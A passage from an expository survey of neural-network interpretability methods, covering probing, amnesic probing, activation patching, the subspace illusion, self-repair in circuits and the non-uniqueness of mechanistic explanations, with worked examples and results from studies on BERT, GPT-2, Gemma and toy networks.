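One of their tests used wav2vec2, a model of spoken language. At the best layer for each property, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the higher score doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the model. In the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker did. The two kinds of probe differed most in a version of the model that the researchers had trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, dropping the speaker left almost all of the variation unexplained, while dropping speech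 sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from those layers better than the baseline.

The encoding probe also gave some support to earlier claims about grammar. In both wav2vec2 and BERT, removing grammatical properties from the probe's inputs increased the unexplained variance, even when the inputs still included information about the words. So a correlation with words doesn't fully account for the grammar that ordinary probes decode, at least if the fixed vector Shen and colleagues used for each word captures the relevant facts about it.

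The method is still observational, as they acknowledge. In the three-unit network, the input x would reconstruct h1 as well as h3. The size of a property's contribution also depends on how richly the researchers describe the property, and can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied a direction that separates images from text in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both. At one early layer, after they subtracted the average activation, this direction accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' squared length. But removing it there lowered the model's accuracy on written navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on Boolean logic rose by 5.6 points.

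### Removing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) set out to test directly whether a model uses a property. They removed the property from the model's activations and checked whether the model got worse at its task. To remove it, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did much better than always choosing the most common label. They did this to the activations that feed into BERT's final step, where it predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

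| Property | Commonest label | Probe's accuracy | BERT after removing the property | BERT after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
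| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT quite well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt performance a lot, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random hurt performance almost as much.

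The finding about phrases is also limited because BERT could see the words it was predicting, whereas in training it had to predict hidden ones. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the drop from random removal. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last layer.

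*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure for removing information with two more precise ones. In two of its three tests, removing random directions did more damage than the original procedure, but this didn't happen with either replacement.

A common shortcut is to remove only the direction that the probe uses. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* why this proves little. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network's answers will stay the same if the rest of the network reads the second copy, and get worse if it reads the first. But the network uses y in the first case, and y is still available to it in the second, so neither result shows whether it needs y.

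Jiang found both patterns. In models that track how deeply brackets are nested, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could read the depth as well as before. In a model that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, removing the direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, while removing everything a linear probe could read eliminated almost all of the accuracy. A simple remedy is to train a new probe after the ablation and see whether it can still read the feature.

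Removing more information may also fail to show whether a model uses what a probe can read. Zhang and colleagues studied BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for interpreting and generating images. They found that a probe limited to one direction in the interpreting pathway was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not specifically impair spatial reasoning. Removing larger groups of directions did impair it, but impaired the control tasks at least as much. The model may use the spatial information in this pathway in a form that researchers can't separate from other things it needs.

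### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching at each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer. The network divides an image into patches and represents each patch with a list of activations called a *token*. An additional token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image, and a standard vision transformer computes its answer from this token alone. Huang and Chang trained their model to count between one and ten black shapes on an otherwise empty grid, which it learned to do perfectly.

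They trained linear probes to read the total from the CLS token or from the token for an image patch containing an object. The patching experiments used pairs of images, such as one with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. They moved the remaining object's token from the two-object run to the same place in the one-object run. This added no new object, but in the middle layers it changed the answer from 1 to 2. Moving the token in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1.

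| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the total? | Does patching the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Not accurately | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The object tokens in the final layers resemble h1 in the three-unit network. They carry the count, but the answer doesn't depend on them. Huang and Chang think that attention has stopped passing information from these tokens to the CLS token by then. After the last attention step, it can't. They suggest that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers, so a patch there doesn't last. Anyone who used the probes alone to explain the network's answers would have picked out two places where patching has no effect.

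The middle-layer object tokens are a less clear example of the reverse. When Huang and Chang took an object's token from an image with three objects and patched it into an image with only that object, the answer rose from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The token seems to carry a rough signal about the other objects, which could be enough to change the answer even though a probe choosing between ten totals would often be wrong. Huang and Chang also used only linear probes, which might have missed information encoded nonlinearly. Elazar and colleagues wrote that a model can't use a property if a probe reads it no better than chance, but this is true only if the probe is powerful enough to find the property.

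Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained network. That is enough to show that decodability and causal influence can differ, but not how often they differ in larger models.

### Directions behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same mismatch in a truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer incorrectly. A probe from earlier work separated true statements from false ones at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. Only 40% of the model's answers were factually correct, so the probe wasn't simply reading the model's upcoming answer.

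The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions to break down the model's activations at this layer. They ranked the directions by how closely each direction, d, lines up with the probe's weights, w, measured as the size of w·d. They also ranked them by *gradient*, which is how much a tiny change in the direction's activity would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 directions on the two lists had only 12 in common, though chance would have given fewer than one.

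Subtracting the contributions of 16 directions that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and subtracting those of 54 changed 27%. Removing directions that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes didn't come from a general breakdown.

The gap between shared and probe-only directions is smaller in the follow-up checks. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the experiment on five samples of the data, the shared directions changed 10.5% of the answers on average, and the probe-only directions 5.9%. When they chose the directions using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. Random directions still changed 1% of the answers in both checks.

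A direction can align closely with the probe's weights and yet rarely be active, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the model ignores most of what the probe reads. A direction with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0 adds nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 10 adds 3. The researchers therefore also selected directions by how much they contributed to the score. The table compares sets of 16 directions.

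| Directions removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The directions that mattered most to the probe also had the largest effect on behaviour, even though the researchers selected them without using the model's answers. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the answers. In this case the probe detected something the model used, but identifying its parts from the probe's weights alone would have been a mistake.

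It is less clear that the model used a representation of truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared directions changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had answered "True" to 710 statements before the directions were removed. The directions may therefore have made the model more likely to answer "True" whatever the statement.

The study is a preprint, and its main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, in a task where the model was told to lie. Ranking directions by gradient is also a rough way to find the ones a model uses, because a gradient describes only very small changes. The directions with the highest gradients changed fewer answers than those closest to the probe's weights.

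### What a probe adds to an intervention

An intervention can show that a state affects the output without showing what information the state carries. Setting the dormant unit h2 to 1 changes the output of the three-unit network, although h2 carries no information about the input. Huang and Chang defend probing on these grounds. They found by patching that object tokens in the middle layers affect the answer, but they could not tell from this alone whether those tokens carry a reliable count or pass on some intermediate signal. Ablation is even less informative about content. If removing a direction makes a model answer "False" more often, the direction might represent truth, confidence or a tendency to agree.

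A defender of interventions can reply that patches from many inputs do reveal content. If patching h3 from a run on 5 always produces 5, and patching it from a run on 7 always produces 7, then h3 must carry the number. This is a good reply when the researcher can construct inputs that differ in exactly the right way. But a successful patch may fit more than one description, as with the BERT state that seemed to represent entailment but turned out to represent two separate words. With a probe, the researcher can check many descriptions against activations she has already recorded. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions to test them.

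To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, the probe and the intervention have to concern the same state, which is easy to get wrong. Jiang points out that each block of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, returns two lists of numbers that have to be added together to give the state after that block. A researcher who probes one list and alters the sum is comparing two different things. Near the first and last layers, the difference between that list and the sum is over 90% of the size of the sum.

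A probe is enough for monitoring for misuse. It is also enough when we only want to know what someone could learn from a model's activations, such as whether they could identify the speakers from a speech model's stored activations.

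## Does a successful patch show where a feature is realised?

An activation patch can change the output in the expected way even if the patched state doesn't realise the feature. To realise the feature, the state must also play the feature's causal role when nobody is intervening, and a successful patch doesn't establish that it does.

### One experiment, step by step

In GPT-2 Small, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass a signal about the repeated name's position to later heads that copy a name. Makelov and colleagues wanted to find where the model stores this signal. They used pairs of prompts about the shop that differ only in whether the names appear as "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". John hands something over in both, so the right answer is always Mary.

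The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and record its answer (the clean run).
2. Run it on the second prompt and store the activation of one component at the last word (the altered run).
3. Run the first prompt again with the stored activation in place of the component's own, and let all later steps recompute.
4. Compare the answer with the one from the clean run.

If the component carries the position signal, the later heads should now look in the wrong place and copy "John".

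The comparison needs a metric. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a *logit*, and the researchers used the difference between two of them:

D = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John".

In clean runs D averages about 3.5, which makes "Mary" e^3.5 or about 33 times as probable as "John". The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = 1 − D after the patch / D before the patch.

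A patch that lowers D from 3.5 to 1.75 has an effect of 50%. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that "John" is more likely. A negative effect means that the patch increased D, making the right answer even more likely relative to "John". The researchers also counted how often patching changed which name was more likely.

### Destroying an answer and restoring it

This experiment destroys a correct answer. A researcher can also work in the other direction, by starting from a prompt with a different answer and inserting one activation from the original run to see whether the original answer returns. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write the two effects as

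destroying: Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)),

restoring: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)).

Here a is the original prompt, a′ is the altered one, and Y is the metric. The first entry in each bracket is the prompt the network runs on, and the second gives the values of the patched part, M. They treat the first effect as a measure of whether M is necessary for the behaviour, and the second of whether M is sufficient.

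The two can disagree. Suppose that two parts each carry the signal for an answer.

| Arrangement | Destroy the signal in one part | Restore the signal in one part |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | The answer survives | The answer returns |
| Both parts are needed | The answer is lost | The answer stays lost |

A researcher who only destroys signals, one part at a time, will miss both parts when either is enough to produce the behaviour, and one who only restores signals this way will miss both when the behaviour needs the two together.

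Restoring an answer is also a weak test of sufficiency, because the rest of the network is still running and may supply something that the restored part needs. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) used a stricter test, searching for a small set of weights that could predict each word from the previous word alone with nearly all the other weights set to zero. In the billion-weight language model Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough. This fragment's log-probabilities for the actual next words correlated at 0.96 with those of a simple table of word pairs. Removing such fragments severely damaged trained models, so the fragments were also necessary. But the same search found fragments in untrained models, although these matched the table less well. Even a strict test of sufficiency therefore needs an untrained network for comparison.

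### The subspace illusion

A researcher who suspects that a feature lies along a direction can patch only that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, h is the hidden state of the current run, and h′ is the state from the other run, the patched state is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)·v.

This replaces the amount of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone.

Makelov and colleagues built their three-unit network to show how this can mislead. On input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Let v be (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit h1 with the dormant unit h2 and leaves out h3, which carries the signal. Now patch from a run on x′ = −1 into a run on x = 1:

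h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (−1, 0, −1),

v·h = 1/√2 and v·h′ = −1/√2, so the difference is −√2,

patched state = (1, 0, 1) − √2·(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (0, −1, 1),

output = 2·(−1) + 1 = −1.

The network now returns exactly what it would have returned for −1. The patch is a complete success by the usual standard, although h3 still holds 1.

The patch works because it turns a difference in h1 into a change in h2. The two runs differ in h1 but not in h2, while the output depends on h2 but not on h1. Patching along the mixture spreads the difference of −2 in h1 across both units, as −1 in each. This gives h2 a value that it never has in normal running, and the effect on the output is complete. If the researcher instead replaces both h1 and h2 completely, the state is (−1, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

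### The effect in real language models

Feed-forward blocks are a likely place for this to happen in a transformer. Each block in GPT-2 Small reduces 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Like h1, these dimensions can still vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues chose the block in layer 8, which lies between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. They used the rotation search of Geiger, Wu and colleagues to find the single direction in the block that most effectively changed the answer, and tested it on sentences with new names, places and wording. They then did the same for the residual stream after layer 8.

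| What they patched at the last word | Normalised effect | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Feed-forward block, layer 8** | | |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that can't | 0% | 0% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| **Residual stream after layer 8** | | |
| The direction they found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
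| Only the part of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part of it that they don't read | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the block behaves like the mixture of h1 and h2. It takes the model almost halfway to the wrong name, but removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminates most of this effect. Replacing the whole block slightly helps the model. The researchers also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The block can hardly have learned that direction in training.

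The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. A patch along one direction could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of that direction. A method called ROME edits a fact by making a small change to a block's weights, and an earlier study had found that it works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in a range of middle layers, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention also depends on the disconnected part. The edit can therefore succeed by opening a route that the model wasn't using, so a successful edit changes the fact without showing where the model stored it.

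### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the rotation search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that such effects are simply facts about distributed representations. Activations vary in many directions as the input changes, and there is no reason to expect them to vary only in directions that affect later steps.

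They first argue that h3 itself counts as an illusion under the test. The test removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output, then patches along the remainder. For h3, which is the direction (0, 0, 1), the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it keeps only 20% of the effect.

The figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, a patch from −1 into 1 gives the state (1, −0.8, 0.6) and an output of −1.6 + 0.6 = −1, which is the complete effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes matters worse for h3, but it removes the loss. The objection still holds in another form. Only one direction in this network, (0, 2, 1), affects the output, so the mixture of h1 and h2 leaves the same remainder as h3 and also passes the test. The test therefore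 can't distinguish the two in such a small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 dimensions that affect the output.

Their second argument is harder to answer. Let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. The output can then be written as

2·h2 + h3 = s − d + h3,

which on an ordinary run is x − x + x. Wu and colleagues point out that a network which computes x − x + x can be seen as copying its input in two ways. Patching s gives x′ − x + x = x′, and patching h3 gives x − x + x′ = x′. On this description the patch reveals a real copy of the input in s, which d normally cancels.

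The state s passes the matched experiments that Craver and colleagues proposed for identifying constituents. With an input of 3, s is 3. Setting s to 0 then changes the output to 0 − 3 + 3 = 0, and setting it to 3 when the input is 0 produces an output of 3. h3 gives the same results. A theorist who accepts those experiments as sufficient must either count s as a constituent too or explain why a mixture of units isn't a proper part.

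Makelov and colleagues accept that two cancelling signals could explain their results but think this is unlikely in GPT-2. The misleading direction exists even when the block's weights are random. If their account is right, nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks took part in every task. They also doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. These arguments concern plausibility and aren't proof, but the result with random weights is good evidence against the claim that the block represents position.

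The two groups also disagree about how to measure a patch's effect. Wu and colleagues count a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the probability of one answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 has a normalised effect of about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably moves the model halfway is important, and three such components together would change the answer.

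Their measurements nevertheless agree. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got the predicted answer in 70% of cases when they patched the residual stream after layer 8, but in only 4% when they patched the block. Patching a direction in any one of the layer's attention heads never worked. Patching the two heads that earlier work had identified as carrying the signal worked in less than 20% of cases, and patching the layer's whole attention output worked in about 48%. If the feature has a realiser at this stage, it is spread over many heads.

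### Values that a network never takes

When it runs normally, the three-unit network can only reach states of the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produces (0, −1, 1), which is outside this range. Researchers can't reject every patch that leaves the range, because a patch on h3 alone does so harmlessly. It produces (1, 0, −1), in which h1 and h3 disagree, but the output ignores h1. The output does respond to the unusual value in the misleading patch, h2 = −1.

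Makelov and colleagues found the same sign of trouble in GPT-2. In ordinary runs, the layer-8 block's contribution to the position signal hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends on the order strongly and in the opposite direction.

A patch is certain to produce a state that the network can reach only if it replaces everything at once, but that reproduces the run it was copied from and doesn't show where the feature is realised. Ablation has a similar problem, because a neuron may never take the value zero. It may never take its average value either, since a unit that is always −1 or 1 may average 0. One precaution is to use more than one kind of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set components to zero in their main experiments, then repeated them with averages and reached the same conclusions.

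Very large values can also hide differences between rival accounts of a network. Many networks use activation functions that level off, such as tanh, which is 0.995 at 3 and practically 1 at 30. If an intervention pushes every unit onto the flat part of the curve, two accounts may predict the same output for that reason alone.

Whether a circuit can leave out a unit also depends on the range of values considered. In the three-unit network, h3 is the whole circuit on ordinary inputs, but it may not be if a fault, an attack or further training activates h2.

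### When other parts compensate

Patching a component can also leave the behaviour unchanged even when that component produces it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it, so her throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, even though her rock broke it.

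A network can have a backup component that compensates when the main one is removed. Suppose that a main component p normally equals x, a backup b equals x − p, and the output is p + b. On an input of 1, p is 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher sets p to 0, b rises to 1 and the output doesn't change. She could conclude that p has no effect, although it produced the whole output until she removed it. If she also holds b at its normal value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows that it depended on p. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a component held in this way a *witness*.

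GPT-2 Small has backups of this kind for the heads that copy the recipient's name. They become active only when a researcher removes the main heads. Researchers call such compensation *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect. The ordinary method scores each group of heads by how much patching it lowers the logit difference. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this method, it wrongly ranked the backups, at 0.74, above the main heads, at 0.14. After they took witnesses into account, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

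Nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, and there are too many combinations to try. The researchers therefore trained a program to find heads that matter together. It gives each head an adjustable chance of being selected, draws sets of heads, patches each set, and raises the chances of heads in sets whose removal does the most damage. It starts with large sets and moves to smaller ones. In some versions it also holds later heads fixed as witnesses.

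They tested it on five tasks in each of three language models. The table gives average scores over the fifteen task-model combinations, on a scale that rewards small circuits and has a maximum of 1.

| Method of choosing heads | Damage from removing the circuit | Performance of the circuit with other heads patched | Damage to the task minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
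| New method, best setting for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the new method is hardly better than patching heads individually. The scores in the second row are inflated because the researchers used those same scores to choose each setting. The new method is much faster on the largest model, where the slowest task takes about 15 minutes instead of 97. Training on sets of heads worked better than training on single heads in all three models. But holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the last score in Qwen3.

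So self-repair can reverse a conclusion about particular heads, although correcting for it doesn't much improve the average circuit. In the small example, the correction also tests p by setting p = 0 and b = 0 together, a state the network never reaches when the input is 1. This is reasonable if the backup should be held at its normal value for the question being asked, but the experiment alone can't establish that it should.

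### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

If a circuit explains how a model does addition, most of its parts should recur from one sum to the next, and removing it should harm addition more than it harms other tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties in five language models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, naming the recipient, and school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this first with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and then with single neurons. Patching every neuron would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with two faster methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The last column compares the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average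 loss from removing another task's.

| Parts | Method | Typical share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur reliably, and for most tasks removing them does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole feed-forward blocks. Removing these blocks may disrupt a task without showing how the model performs it, just as cutting a building's power stops the lift without showing how the lift works. Li and Subramani also suggest that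 different tasks may use different features in the same block, or that models may reuse general operations, in which case the shared parts are worth studying in their own right.

Addition was a partial exception. Removing only the components that one circuit in a pair had and the other lacked made the model lose 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Removing a task's neurons harms that task far more than others, but only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example belong to the task's circuit. This fits the causal-role view, on which different neurons can fill the same role on different inputs. On the constitutive view, the explanation of one sum might not apply to the next. Some of the variation may be noise in the estimates, so the measurements can't settle which view is right. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks shared only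 23% of their combined members, less than the 56% shared by EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks.

Sparse autoencoders don't seem to solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of autoencoder directions were about as specific as circuits of neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

### What a patching study must add

Makelov and colleagues' work on the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is a good example of the evidence needed beyond a successful patch. The effect survived when they kept only the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads read. They also worked out, without the rotation search, which direction in the stream would most shift those heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the direction from the search was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. The earlier heads that signal position write to the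 direction from the search. Everything earlier layers contribute at the last word has to pass through the stream, so no hidden route could bypass the patch.

This evidence links the state to what produces it and what uses it in ordinary runs, which a change in the output alone can't do. It supports the claim that something close to this direction carries the position of the name. If so, the heads that write the signal are among its causes, and the state in the residual stream is the candidate for what realises the feature.

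A claim about realisation also needs checks against the other problems. The researcher should patch the whole component as well as the direction, and check whether the part that produces the effect takes values it also takes in ordinary runs. She should repeat the search on a network with random weights. If removing a candidate has no effect, she should remove or hold fixed its possible backups before calling it irrelevant. If removing it harms performance, she should check whether it harms unrelated tasks equally. The verdict on s and h3 depends on whether a mixture of units can be a part, so she has to say which parts she is considering and why.

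Even a successful patch may leave more than one candidate for what realises a feature. Joshi and colleagues say that a successful ablation of a circuit is "not yet a unique localisation", and the same is true of directions. The direction that Makelov and colleagues derived from the heads' attention also worked as a patch, with an effect of 111.5%. Its cosine with the direction from the search is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees, so patching succeeded with two clearly different directions for the same feature.

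## Is there a single answer to what realises a feature?

The two directions that worked as patches in GPT-2 may be rough estimates of the same state. The problem is more serious if a network has several incompatible candidate realisers that all pass the tests. If nothing about the network decides between them, the constitutive view requires explanations to identify a fact that doesn't exist. The causal-role view also has a problem if several different algorithms pass the tests, because then the network's behaviour under intervention doesn't determine what the role is.

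Several explanations of a network can be compatible. In the variant network, a and b realise the feature together, and high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network can both be true. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

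### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including these two:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B),

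(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A).

One way to explain the network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, which can often be done in more than one way. Suppose two units both equal A + B, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "on", a unit computes A OR B, and if we count only 2 as "on", it computes A AND B. We can therefore read one unit as OR and the other as AND, or the reverse, and later units can combine the two into XOR either way. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

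The other way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched all groups of units for mappings where interchange interventions gave exactly the results the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

They repeated both searches on networks of different sizes that they had trained on various logic gates.

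| Search | Median number of explanations, 2 units per hidden layer | Median number of explanations, 5 units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the work of its last few layers. Any circuit for the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

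The circuit counts overstate the problem somewhat, because adding an idle unit to a working circuit produces another working circuit that is counted separately. Running a circuit alone shows only whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, not whether the full network relies on it. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed the intervention tests that proponents of the causal-role view recommend.

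Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for explanations, such as requiring researchers to show that any component they leave out makes no causal difference. They doubt that a preference for small circuits would be enough to single out one explanation, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different one because it uses one more unit. They also take seriously the pragmatic answer that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. But someone who gives this answer can no longer say that an explanation must identify *the* realiser.

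### Any algorithm in any network

The mappings in the XOR network matched variables with groups of whole units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may first recode each layer in any way that loses no information. They proved that any network can then be aligned with any algorithm for its task, on five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of sentences.
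- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The algorithm fits into the network. One can match its variables to units in the order of computation, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The alignment covers interchange interventions, including nested ones, in which the inserted value comes from a run that the researcher has already altered.

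The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a network that computes XOR. Suppose someone claims that it first computes P = A OR B, and then answers 1 if P is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. By the second assumption, each of the four inputs produces different activations in the hidden layer, so a recoding can work like a lookup table:

1. Use the activations to identify the input.
2. Write the value of P for that input in one slot, and the input itself in another.
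3. Let the experimenter replace P with its value from another run.
4. Convert the two slots back into activations. If the combination never occurs in an ordinary run, choose some unused activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give.

| Input in the second slot | If P is 0 | If P is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | Ordinary activations, answer 0 | Unused activations that lead to 1 |
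| A = 0, B = 1 | Unused activations that lead to 0 | Ordinary activations, answer 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | Unused activations that lead to 0 | Ordinary activations, answer 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | Unused activations that lead to 0 | Ordinary activations, answer 0 |

Every patch now gives the result that the algorithm predicts, however the network computes XOR. But whoever fills in the table has to work out the algorithm's answers in advance and find activations that produce them, so the algorithm is built into the table, though the claim attributes it to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

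The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is essential. In the first hidden layer of the same/different network, p1 and p2 are both 0 for two circles and for two squares. No recoding of that layer can separate these cases, so the network can't be aligned with an algorithm that stores the first shape there. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

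### Learning the maps

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power. The simplest matched variables with groups of units, the next were linear maps of the kind used in the earlier rotation search, and the most powerful were small reversible neural networks.

The first test used a network trained on the same/different task. With linear maps, the two comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the network makes them. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. An algorithm that only stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible networks were too small to learn the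 map it needed.

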